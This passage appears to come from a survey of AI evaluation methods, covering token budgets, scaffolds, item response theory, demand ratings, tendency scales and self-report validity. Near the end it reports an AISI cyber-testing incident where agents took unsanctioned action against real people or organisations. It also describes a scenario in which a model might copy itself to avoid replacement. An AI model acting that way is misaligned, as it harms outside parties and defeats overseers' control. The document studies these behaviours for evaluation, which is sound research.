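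The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' time horizon on cybersecurity tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, at an 80% success rate. For models released over the past year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the hardest tasks first, which lowers newer models' measured performance the most.

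Whether scores plateau depends on the scaffold as well as the model. HealthBench scores barely rose with longer runs. But when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the share of good answers rose from 50% to 78%. To get that benefit, a user would need a way to identify the best of the ten answers. Scores can also stay flat and then rise as the token budget grows. On AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished until it had at least 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 20 million would have shown no completions.

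The curve S(t) can't fall, because it is based on the best answer so far, but extra effort doesn't always help in practice. Without feedback, some models on HealthBench reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Kapoor and colleagues found that raising the reasoning setting left accuracy the same or lowered it in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applied lower spending limits to finished runs of security agents. Success rose with the budget on one benchmark, but on another the runs that spent more didn't necessarily do better.

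Calculating results for smaller budgets from one long run takes much less compute than rerunning the test at each budget. But an agent that knows it has only a million tokens left may hurry or submit earlier, so the calculated score can differ from its score under a real limit. METR tested a larger budget directly by raising Opus 4.5's limit in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

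The unit of effort matters too, because a token limit, a time limit and a spending limit can each favour different models. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts an output token as two new input tokens, and an input token that the host has stored from an earlier call as a tenth of a new one. A run with 100,000 new input tokens, 50,000 output tokens and a million stored input tokens therefore counts as 300,000 new input tokens, although the raw total is 1.15 million tokens.

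### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

*Agent in a Bottle* runs every model in OpenCode with the same limits of 10 hours and 5 million weighted tokens. This shows which model does better in that scaffold. Running each model in the best scaffold known for it would instead show which available combination of model and scaffold does better. Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what AI can currently do.

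Testing all models with the same scaffold can favour those that suit it. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so using either scaffold for both models would help one of them. In Dan and colleagues' table, GLM-5.3 leads Inkling by 12.5 points with Pi, 4.8 points with OpenCode, and 5.0 points when each model uses its best scaffold.

Tailored scaffolds favour models that have had more engineering work. A large developer can spend months fitting a product to its own model, while a new model from a small laboratory may have nothing comparable. Testers can also put more effort into some models than others. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its main paper on time horizons and did less for the rest. Choosing whichever scaffold scores best on the test itself also inflates the result,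 as it does with prompts.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that common scaffolds miss real progress. It claims that much of the recent improvement in practical use came from Claude Code and Codex, which METR's results don't capture because METR uses its own scaffold. METR's comparison is evidence against this for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 working alone on its tasks, but it doesn't show whether the claim holds when people use these products interactively.

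*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that, when a company wants its own tools used, outside auditors should test the model with both those tools and a standard setup, and publish both scores. This costs more, but it shows readers how much of a model's lead depends on its scaffold. A leaderboard is harder to interpret when some models run with their company's tools and others with a standard setup. In Dan and colleagues' main results, most Claude and GPT models run in their developers' products and the open models run in mini-swe-agent. Opus 5's lead over Kimi K3, 99.4% to 97.5%, is therefore a lead for one combination of model and scaffold over another, which Dan and colleagues make clear by defining each "system" as a model, a reasoning setting and a scaffold.

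### When the scaffold is part of the system

A scaffold a company sells with its model counts as part of the system. A developer choosing a model to build on will probably use a different one, so the results should hold across several scaffolds. For a dangerous capability, testers should look for the model's best performance across all the scaffolds an attacker has the resources to build.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to calculate how much the reliability of rankings depends on whether the scaffold counts as part of the system. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the ranking reflects only real differences. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves.

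The reason is that a model's advantage under one scaffold may disappear under another. Their formula for ranking models is

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/T + V_MS/S + V_R/(T × S))

where T is the number of tasks and S the number of scaffolds. V_M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, V_MT is the variance from models suiting different tasks, V_MS is the variance from models suiting different scaffolds, and V_R is the remaining variance. More tasks shrink the second and fourth terms of the denominator but leave V_MS/S unchanged.

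Suppose V_M, V_MT and V_MS are all 1 and V_R is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.64. Adding tasks can raise it to at most 0.67, while adding two scaffolds raises it to 0.78. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153 on the web-browsing benchmark that Kapoor and colleagues used.

These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also estimate how closely two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, and the 95% interval for the web-browsing benchmark runs from 0.004 to 0.577. Even so, a tester who wants to rank models on a benchmark like this would do better to add a third or fourth scaffold than to write more tasks.

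## Placing systems and tasks on a common scale

Extra scaffolds and tasks make a ranking on one benchmark more reliable, but they don't help compare models tested on different benchmarks. A model that scores 60% on school mathematics may well be weaker than one that scores 20% on research problems. Examiners have the same problem when pupils sit different papers, and they usually solve it with item response theory, which puts pupils' ability and question difficulty on one scale.

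### Ability and difficulty from a table of marks

The usual formula for the probability that a model gets an item right is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

- θ (theta) is the model's ability, here a single number.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply success rises with ability.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability.

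A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. The further apart the two are, the more certain the result, especially if the discrimination is high:

| θ − b | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| a = 1.5 | 5% | 18% | 50% | 82% | 95% |

The Rasch model, which PromptEval applies to prompts, is the version in which a is 1 for every item. Another version, for multiple-choice questions, adds a guessing rate c:

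P(success) = c + (1 − c)σ(a(θ − b))

Even a hopeless model then succeeds with probability c.

The tester sees only a table of right and wrong answers, so a program has to find the parameter values that make that table most probable. Suppose three items have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a = 1, and a model gets the first two right and the third wrong. If θ were 0, the probability of this result would be 0.73 × 0.50 × 0.73, or 0.27. It would be 0.32 if θ were 1 and 0.23 if θ were 2. The best estimate of θ is about 0.8, where the probability is highest.

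In practice the difficulties are unknown too. The program starts from rough guesses and adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and discriminations in small steps until the fit stops improving. If a model gets everything right, a higher θ always makes its perfect record more probable, so its estimated ability would keep rising. To prevent this, most programs also pull extreme values slightly towards the middle.

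### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

The formula uses only the difference θ − b, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Neither does multiplying them all by 100 and dividing every a by 100. For example, a model with θ = 2 succeeds 82% of the time on an item with b = 1 and a = 1.5, and so does a model with θ = 200 on an item with b = 100 and a = 0.015. The analyst therefore has to choose the zero point and the unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, and it makes no sense to say that a model with θ = 2 is twice as able as one with θ = 1.

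Even the claim that two gaps are equal depends on the choice of the logistic curve. Replacing every θ and b with e^θ and e^b, and rewriting the formula to match, would leave all the predicted scores the same. But models that had gained one unit a year on the old scale would now seem to be speeding up.

### Joining benchmarks through shared models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, apply the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

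score(m, j) = σ(α_j(C_m − D_j))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_j is the difficulty of benchmark j, and α_j is the benchmark's slope, which serves as its discrimination parameter.

Two models that took different tests can be compared through a third model that took both. Suppose all slopes are 1. Model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 73% on the same benchmark, which places it 1 unit above A. B also scores 27% on a hard benchmark, which places that benchmark's difficulty 1 unit above B. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so it is 2 units above A. An error in one score shifts every estimate that depends on it. If an unsuitable scaffold had lowered B's score on the hard benchmark to 12%, C would appear to be 3 units above A.

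Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models link few benchmarks to each other. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an older common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 was at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

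As a check, they used these values to predict METR's time horizons. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models that had both figures and tested it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while GPQA-Diamond scores alone explained 75% in the same test. This is reasonable evidence that the joined scale carries more information than a typical single benchmark.

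The scale doesn't account separately for test conditions, so the fit attributes any effect of the scaffold to capability or difficulty. Many of the scores came from outside sources that used different scaffolds for different models. Guessing also distorts the estimates, because the main formula runs from 0% to 100% but blind guessing among four options gives about 25%. On such a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that knows nothing lands only 1.1 units below the benchmark's difficulty, since σ(−1.1) ≈ 0.25.

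Ho and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. Their method uses average scores rather than results on individual items, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight even though no answers had changed. A single number also can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its position on the scale predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images. A set with more coding benchmarks would presumably have moved Claude models up the scale.

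### Rating what each item demands

Item response theory can't give the difficulty of an item until models have attempted it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a study published in Nature, get round this by rating the items themselves. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand that an item can make:

- Eleven cover cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning, attention, and working out what other people believe.
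- Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the natural sciences.
- Two cover things that make an item harder without needing a further skill, namely how unusual it is and how long it would take a competent person.

A nineteenth figure, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. It records the answer format's effect on guessing separately from the other eighteen figures.

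Each rubric runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5+, with three example items per level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might get level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten should succeed at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in a thousand at level 4. Zhou and colleagues based this spacing on education statistics and their own judgement, and didn't test it on people. They also treat level 4 as twice the demand of level 2. This too is a convention, but it doesn't change when new models arrive.

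GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The ratings show that many benchmarks test more than their designers said. For example, a set of civil service exam questions is supposed to measure logical reasoning but also makes considerable demands on most of the other scales.

The researchers then ran 15 models on all the items, from Babbage-002, which got 10% of them right, to OpenAI's o1, which got 84%. To find a model's level in logical reasoning, they proceed in three steps:

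1. At each level, they keep only the items on which no other demand is higher. An item with level 3 for logic and level 5 for medical knowledge drops out, because a failure on it might have nothing to do with logic.
2. They plot the model's success rate at each level.
3. They fit a falling logistic curve to the points. The ability is roughly the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

After the first step, 3,785 natural science items remained. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of them right, and its ability score was 4.3. If the test had contained 500 copies of every level-5 item, the model's average would have fallen below 40%, but its success rate at each level, and therefore its ability score, would have stayed the same.

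Ability estimates near the top of the scale are less reliable. Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 so that every curve comes down, and they give this point half the weight in the fit. It has little effect on the estimate for a model whose success rate falls to 50% at level 3. But o1 still succeeded often at level 5, the highest level in the data, so its estimated abilities above 5 depend heavily on the artificial point.

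### Predictions on new tasks

To test whether the ratings are useful, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model to estimate its success on an item from only the item's 19 ratings. Each predictor was a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees. They compared it with a random forest that used a standard numerical summary of the words in the question, and with a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained to predict success from the full text. For each model tested, training the Llama predictor took 300 hours on a graphics processor, while training the ratings-based predictor took four seconds on a laptop.

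The measure is AUROC. Take one item that the model solved and one that it failed, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives the solved one the better chance, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate ones:

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word summary | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
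| Items from unseen tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Items from unseen benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The ratings matched the trained Llama on familiar tasks and outperformed it on new ones, where predictions are most useful. On unseen benchmarks, their predicted probabilities were also off by about 4 points on average, compared with 12 for Llama.

Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5 without a rubric. They report that this single rating reached an AUROC of about 0.70 on both unseen tasks and unseen benchmarks, slightly better than the trained Llama on unseen benchmarks. The detailed ratings improved on this by about 0.11 on unseen tasks and 0.05 on unseen benchmarks, but a good part of the predictive power comes from knowing roughly how hard an item is.

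Predictive performance for o1 fell from 0.853 to 0.710 on unseen benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard items. If so, today's models, which are far stronger than o1, would be even harder to predict with this set of items. The researchers propose a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10+, so that the old levels can keep their meaning.

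### What the ratings still depend on

Zhou and colleagues estimate each model's abilities from that model's results alone, so testing a sixteenth model wouldn't change the other 15 profiles. With a scale fitted to many models at once, adding a model could change them. The ADeLe Team, which produced the ratings, points out that a statistical search for underlying abilities can only find those on which models differ. If every model in the set can follow instructions, the search won't identify instruction-following as an ability. The team cites three analyses of language models, which found three, one and two underlying abilities respectively.

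To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of items themselves and settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o agreed well with the ratings they settled on, scoring 0.86 on an index where researchers usually accept 0.7. Zhou and colleagues repeated the work with other annotating models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.83 on the index, and its ratings predicted success almost as well as GPT-4o's. With the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, agreement fell to 0.74, and AUROC on familiar tasks fell from about 0.84 to 0.80.

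GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict. It remained the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, so the result probably isn't mainly due to GPT-4o rating the tasks it can solve as easy.

A model's profile depends on the mix of items more than the claim of an absolute scale suggests. Benchmark items that are high on one demand tend to be high on others, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the selection in step 1 makes the curves depend on these correlations. Items that mix fewer demands could give the same model a somewhat different profile.

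The ratings also reflect test conditions. Unguessability was the second most useful of the 19 numbers for predicting success, which fits the earlier evidence about how much answer options help. A predictor that used only an item's unguessability, unusualness and length reached 0.742 on familiar tasks. But the ratings barely reflect wording. Two similar phrasings of a question would typically get the same levels, even if the model answers only one correctly. The brittleness that Faghih and colleagues measured would therefore appear only as unexplained error.

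### How a change of format moves the scale

Suppose a multiple-choice item has difficulty b = 1 and discrimination a = 1.5, and a model has ability θ = 2. The model's chance of success is σ(1.5 × 1), or 82%. Removing the answer options may make the item harder. If b rises to 1.8, the chance falls to σ(1.5 × 0.2), or 57%, with no change in the model's ability.

This does little harm as long as the item gets harder by the same amount for every model. A model with θ = 3 would fall from 95% to 86% and stay ahead. The tester can record two difficulties for the item, one per format, and keep one ability per model.

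The scores alone don't prove that the model's ability stayed the same. A model with θ = 1.2 facing an item with b = 1 also succeeds 57% of the time, so the tester could equally say that the item is as hard as before and the model is less able without options. Only the difference between θ and b affects the score. To estimate θ and b separately, the tester has to assume that either the model's ability or the difficulty of some items stayed fixed.

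Now suppose a second model shows the reverse pattern, with 57% on the multiple-choice version and 82% on the open-ended one. Using the same difficulties, its estimated ability is 1.2 from the multiple-choice results and 2.8 from the open-ended ones. No single θ fits both, and changing the difficulties or discriminations doesn't help, because the first model would have to be abler than the second to fit the multiple-choice results and less able to fit the open-ended ones. A single ranking would hide this disagreement, so the tester can instead give each model a separate ability for each format, or add a term for how well each model handles each format.

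Measurement invariance means that once θ is known, nothing else about the model or the test version changes the chance of success on an item. In the first example, invariance fails between formats but holds between models, so comparing models within either format is still fair. With the second model, it fails between models too.

An item shows what psychologists call differential item functioning if two systems of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly because they belong to different groups or took different versions of the test. If removing the answer options from a multiple-choice test made every item 0.8 units harder, the tester could correct for it by shifting the whole scale by 0.8. But removing them may make a question that models usually solve by elimination 2 units harder and leave the difficulty of a calculation unchanged, and no single shift can correct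 for both. To find such items, testers choose anchor items that they believe to be stable, use them to align the two versions, and look for other items whose difficulty still differs.

### A test across languages

Translation changes a question's formulation but is supposed to keep its meaning, so it offers a way to test these ideas on real data. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages*, ran about 100 models on two translated benchmarks, one with 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and the other a version of MMLU with 400 questions in seven languages. They fitted the three versions of the formula separately in each language and compared the results.

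Translating a test can change which items are hardest. In the simplest version of the formula, the average correlation between the difficulty rankings in two languages was 0.50 for mathematics and 0.52 for MMLU. It was 0.72 between German and Russian on the mathematics problems and only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Guessing rates correlated at about 0.35. Discrimination, which is how well an item separates strong models from weak ones, correlated at only about 0.10, so an item that separates them well in one language may do so poorly in another.

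To test for differential item functioning, Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors to align each language with English, then tested the remaining items. On average, 48% of the tested mathematics problems and 32% of the tested MMLU questions had become significantly harder or easier relative to the rest. Swahili was the worst case, at 63% and 69%. Across both benchmarks, the average shift would change a model's chance of solving an item by about 22 percentage points if that chance were otherwise 50%.

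The headline percentages exclude the anchors. If all the anchors are stable, the shares of the whole benchmarks are closer to 36% and 24%. The test also can't distinguish a bad translation from a topic on which the models were trained on less Swahili text. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may well be more consistent.

Model rankings carried over between languages better than the estimates for individual items did. Dhar and colleagues used the simplest formula to choose the most informative half of the items in one language, then ranked models on those items in another. For models not used in choosing the items, the correlation with the ranking on the full benchmark was 0.95 for mathematics and 0.88 for MMLU. With the formula that includes discrimination and guessing, it was 0.96 for mathematics and 0.73 for MMLU. Shifts in individual items partly cancel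 out over a whole test, and a formula with more parameters per item isn't more reliable if those parameters don't carry over.

These rates provide little evidence about the effect of changing the answer format, which is a different kind of change, but the same procedure would work for it. A tester could fit the multiple-choice and open-ended versions separately and see which items changed position on the scale.

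### Whether a fitted ability explains anything

Voudouris and colleagues, who treat a capability as a disposition, object to inferring abilities from fitted latent variables. They argue that such a variable summarises a pattern in the results but doesn't identify its cause. Their complaint that "hard" can come to mean only "the model got it wrong" also applies to the joined benchmark scale. Larger models tend to be better at both arithmetic and law, and one number can describe this well, but the cause could be a shared skill or just more training text on both subjects.

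The best reply is that there is no reason to expect a mere summary to predict data that didn't go into it. Ho and colleagues' scale predicted time horizons for models left out of the fit. Zhou and colleagues go further, because their ratings don't use the tested models' scores. A rubric that was badly wrong about what makes an item hard would fail to predict results on unseen benchmarks. Their approach therefore isn't circular, and the ADeLe Team uses predictive power as its main argument against scales that depend on the set of models.

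Zhou and colleagues say that their method allows causal explanation, and that a model fails an item because one of its abilities falls short of the item's demand. Accurate predictions are evidence for this, but their data can't show it, because they used existing items without changing them. In these benchmarks, items that demand a lot of abstraction nearly always demand a lot of critical thinking too, so a predictor can do well even if nobody knows which of the two demands causes the model to fail.

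Showing that an ability causes success would take an experiment that raises one demand without changing the others. To test whether logical reasoning limits a model, the tester could add steps to a deduction while keeping the vocabulary, length and answer format the same. If success falls as the model's curve predicts, that is some evidence that the ability is a cause. If success falls just as much when the tester adds irrelevant words instead of steps, the scale was measuring something else.

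## Measuring safety properties and behavioural tendencies

Success curves like these are based on the assumption that more ability never lowers the chance of success. A model won't fail an item because it is too good at logic, for example. But too much of a tendency can be as bad as too little. A model that avoids all risk turns down good bets, and a model that seeks out risk accepts bad ones.

To measure an ability, a tester can look for the conditions in which the model performs best, but caution and honesty have no best performance and depend on what the situation rewards. In July 2026, UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Nine of the 10 seem to have come from the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, based on the count in Anthropic's *An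 alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The rate of nine in 43 (21%) describes one unusual situation. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. According to Cyber Daily, AISI explained that a set-up mistake had left the task without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive solutions. The same models might have behaved well on a task they could solve. In the notation of Voudouris and colleagues, the incident gives p(v | π, θ) at only one value of π, whereas the tendency is the pattern across all values of π.

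The effects of wording are also harder to dismiss as noise for questions about values than for arithmetic, because rewording a question about values may give the model different cues about what the user wants to hear. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, put factual questions and survey questions about opinions to four families of open models. They varied the wording, layout, labels and order of options, and measured how often a model gave its most common answer to each question. This consistency averaged 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinions. When only the instructions were paraphrased, the figures were 0.938 and 0.888.

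### An ideal band

Most tests of tendencies report a single rate, such as the share of biased replies, and that rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, instead puts tendencies and items on one scale, much as item response theory does for abilities. Each item has an ideal band between a lower and an upper limit.

One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the second option is best. An overcautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the third. On their scale of risk aversion, the limits for this item are −3 and 1. The probability of choosing correctly is

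P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's level of the tendency, l and u are the item's lower and upper limits, and σ is the logistic function from the ability formula. The first σ term is small when the model has too little of the tendency, and the second is small when it has too much. A and a′ depend on r, which is half the width of the band, and on a, the item's discrimination:

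r = (u − l)/2

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1/σ(a′r)²

With a = 1, the formula gives these probabilities for the choice of bets:

| Risk aversion θ | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the right choice | 17% | 54% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 54% | 17% |

The formula needs the corrections A and a′ when the band is narrow. For example, if a model has to choose between a red pot holding $100 and a blue pot holding $101, even a slight preference for red will make it fail. The band is therefore narrow, but a model with a suitable level should still get the item right every time. Without the corrections, a model in the middle of a band one unit wide would succeed only 39% of the time. Correction A raises the peak to 100%, and a′ makes the sides steeper so that the chance of success at each limit stays near 50%. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second σ term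 becomes 1 and the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested four tendencies:

- preference for red over blue
- risk aversion
- extraversion
- ultracrepidarianism, which means giving opinions on things one doesn't know about.

They wrote a rubric for each tendency, with levels from −3 to +3, and GPT-4.1 used the rubrics to set the limits of every item. The roughly 250 multiple-choice questions per tendency were easy enough that a wrong answer would reflect the tendency rather than a lack of ability. They then fitted each model's θ to its answers, as for abilities.

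In a test of the scale, 12 models received system prompts telling them to lean one way or the other, at seven strengths from −3 to +3. For most combinations of model and tendency, the measured level correlated with the instructed level at 0.9 or more. Exceptions included a Nemotron model whose measured introversion hardly followed the instructions (a correlation of 0.12). The models also differed without these prompts. Llama 3.2, for example, had a risk aversion of −2.79, close to the reckless end of the scale. The correlations show that the scale responds to real changes in behaviour, but this is a fairly easy check, because telling a model to love risk is bound to affect its choice between bets. All the questions were multiple choice, so the levels might not carry over to open conversation.

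### Predicting results on other tasks

A harder test is whether tendencies help predict success on tasks that weren't designed to measure them. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used the same kind of predictor as Zhou and colleagues, and compared versions that used only 18 ability ratings with versions that also used ratings for tendencies.

The first set had 360 questions, each with a passage of text. For half of the questions, the passage did not contain the answer, so a model would do badly if it always answered or if it declined too often. Adding the rating for ultracrepidarianism raised the average AUROC by 0.016 to 0.019, depending on how the system prompt had biased the models. The second set was six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams. On new items from familiar benchmarks, the ratings for tendencies added only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. On benchmarks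 that the predictor had never seen, they added 0.019, and AUROC improved for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.007).

These gains are small. They are also only indirect evidence for the measured levels, because the extra inputs were ratings of the items, not the models' own values of θ. The results show that an item's ideal band affects which models succeed on it, but not how well a model's level of risk aversion from one test predicts its choices in another.

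### Asking models about themselves

An easier way to measure a tendency is to ask the model about it. Earlier studies found that models' answers to personality questionnaires predicted their behaviour poorly, but those questionnaires were about human traits, which may not suit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, addressed this problem by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. In 240 of them, the model rated its agreement with a statement about itself from 1 to 5. The other 60 each described a scenario with four possible responses. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

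The questionnaire did well on the usual internal checks. The direct statements formed five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Answers within each group agreed closely, and the same groups appeared in both halves of the data.

Contreras also computed an expected score for the seven models whose answer probabilities were available. These scores correlated at 0.999 with the averages of the 30 sampled answers. This is to be expected, since both methods estimate the same number. If a model answers 4 with probability 0.7 and 5 with probability 0.3, its expected score is 4.3, and the average of many sampled answers will be close to 4.3.

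The format of the question mattered far more. The models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on scenarios about the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.067. Noise could explain some of this, because each tendency had 20 statements but only five scenarios. But hiding a strong relationship would take a lot of noise. Even if the reliability of the statements were 0.9 and that of the scenarios only 0.4, the two would still correlate at about 0.6 (the square root of 0.9 × 0.4) if they measured exactly the same tendency.

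Contreras then compared the self-descriptions with behaviour. The models wrote 2,500 replies to 20 everyday prompts that gave them room to be cautious, wordy or bold. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three language models judged all of them. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

| Tendency | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
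|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

People's ratings were far from perfectly reliable, but a perfect questionnaire could still have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 with them. The models' self-descriptions failed most clearly on guardedness. People and judges agreed with each other best on this trait, but the self-descriptions did not predict their ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The self-descriptions did best on verbosity, but with only 25 models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70.

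### The multitrait-multimethod table

A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other ways of measuring the same trait, and discriminant validity if it doesn't agree too closely with measures of other traits. If a test of caution ranked models in the same order as a test of wordiness, both tests would probably be measuring something in common.

Psychologists check both with a multitrait-multimethod table, which shows the correlations between several traits, each measured in several ways. Here is an invented example with two traits and two methods:

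| | Caution, asked | Wordiness, asked | Caution, observed | Wordiness, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, asked | (0.90) | | | |
| Wordiness, asked | 0.30 | (0.90) | | |
| Caution, observed | **0.65** | 0.10 | (0.85) | |
| Wordiness, observed | 0.15 | **0.60** | 0.25 | (0.85) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, or how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself. The bold numbers are correlations between different measures of the same trait, so they should be high. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method (0.30 and 0.25) and those where both the trait and the method differ (0.10 and 0.15). If caution and wordiness correlated at 0.80 in the questionnaire but 0.25 in observed behaviour, the questionnaire would mostly be measuring a general style of answering.

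In Contreras's study, the 0.999 measures reliability, like the numbers in brackets. The −0.067 and the correlations between self-report and people's ratings measure convergent validity, like the numbers in bold. The questionnaire is therefore reliable but has almost no convergent validity. It does separate the traits to some extent. Self-reported guardedness, for example, was nearly unrelated to the other four traits, so the questionnaire consistently measures something distinct, but it has little to do with how guarded the models are.

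The methods in the table have to differ enough from one another, because similar methods can share a bias. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. A tester who used only model judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. Contreras calls this difference suggestive, since it rests on 25 models and one uncorrected test (p = 0.04), but it makes sense that a model describing itself and a model judging another might share a bias. Simple counts avoid that problem. Self-reported verbosity correlated at just 0.12 with the number of words per reply.

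The same table can test whether a result depends on format. Each answer format becomes a method, and traits such as bias and sycophancy replace caution and wordiness.

### How much of an answer comes from the prompt

Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, measured how much the prompt alone changes models' questionnaire answers. They had 13 small open models take two human personality tests while playing five characters. They wrote five equivalent versions each of the character's description, the instructions, the item and the answer symbols, and combining these gave 625 prompts for each item and character.

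For most models, switching between two equivalent prompts changed the answers by an average of half a point to one point on the five-point scale. Changing the instructions or the answer symbols, such as from 1–5 to A–E, usually had more effect than rewording the item or the character description. A tester who only paraphrases the questions will therefore miss much of this variation.

They also compared the prompt's effect with the character's, using

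artefact share = variation explained by the prompt's form / (that variation + variation explained by the character)

For example, if the four parts of the prompt explained 30% of the variation in answers and the character explained 20%, the artefact share would be 60%. For most models, the share was above 50% on most items. Even for the largest models, which had 14 billion parameters, it was above 50% on some items.

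These shares depend on how different the characters are. Schwager and colleagues took their characters from an existing dataset and acknowledge that the descriptions may contain little information about the traits tested, which would inflate the artefact share. They also read the answers from token probabilities, which can differ from what a model would write. But their design separates the effect of the prompt from that of the trait being measured, which a single questionnaire score can't do. They also warn that a model can look stable because it fails to use part of the prompt, which is why Llama-3.2-1B hardly reacted to some changes.

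### Questionnaires and agents

The gap between what models say they would do and what they do may be wider for agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that relying on safety questionnaires means assuming that a model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold, and that its behaviour carries over from one real situation to the next.

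They illustrate the first with a model that works at an AI company. In the questionnaire version, the model reads in the prompt that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it has the means to copy itself, then answers whether it would do so. An agent doing that job might instead get the news from one line in a cheerful email about a software update, surrounded by lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a list of files. Nobody would point out that the email matters or offer the agent a yes-or-no choice. To misbehave, it would have to notice the opportunity, work out a plan and carry it out over many steps.

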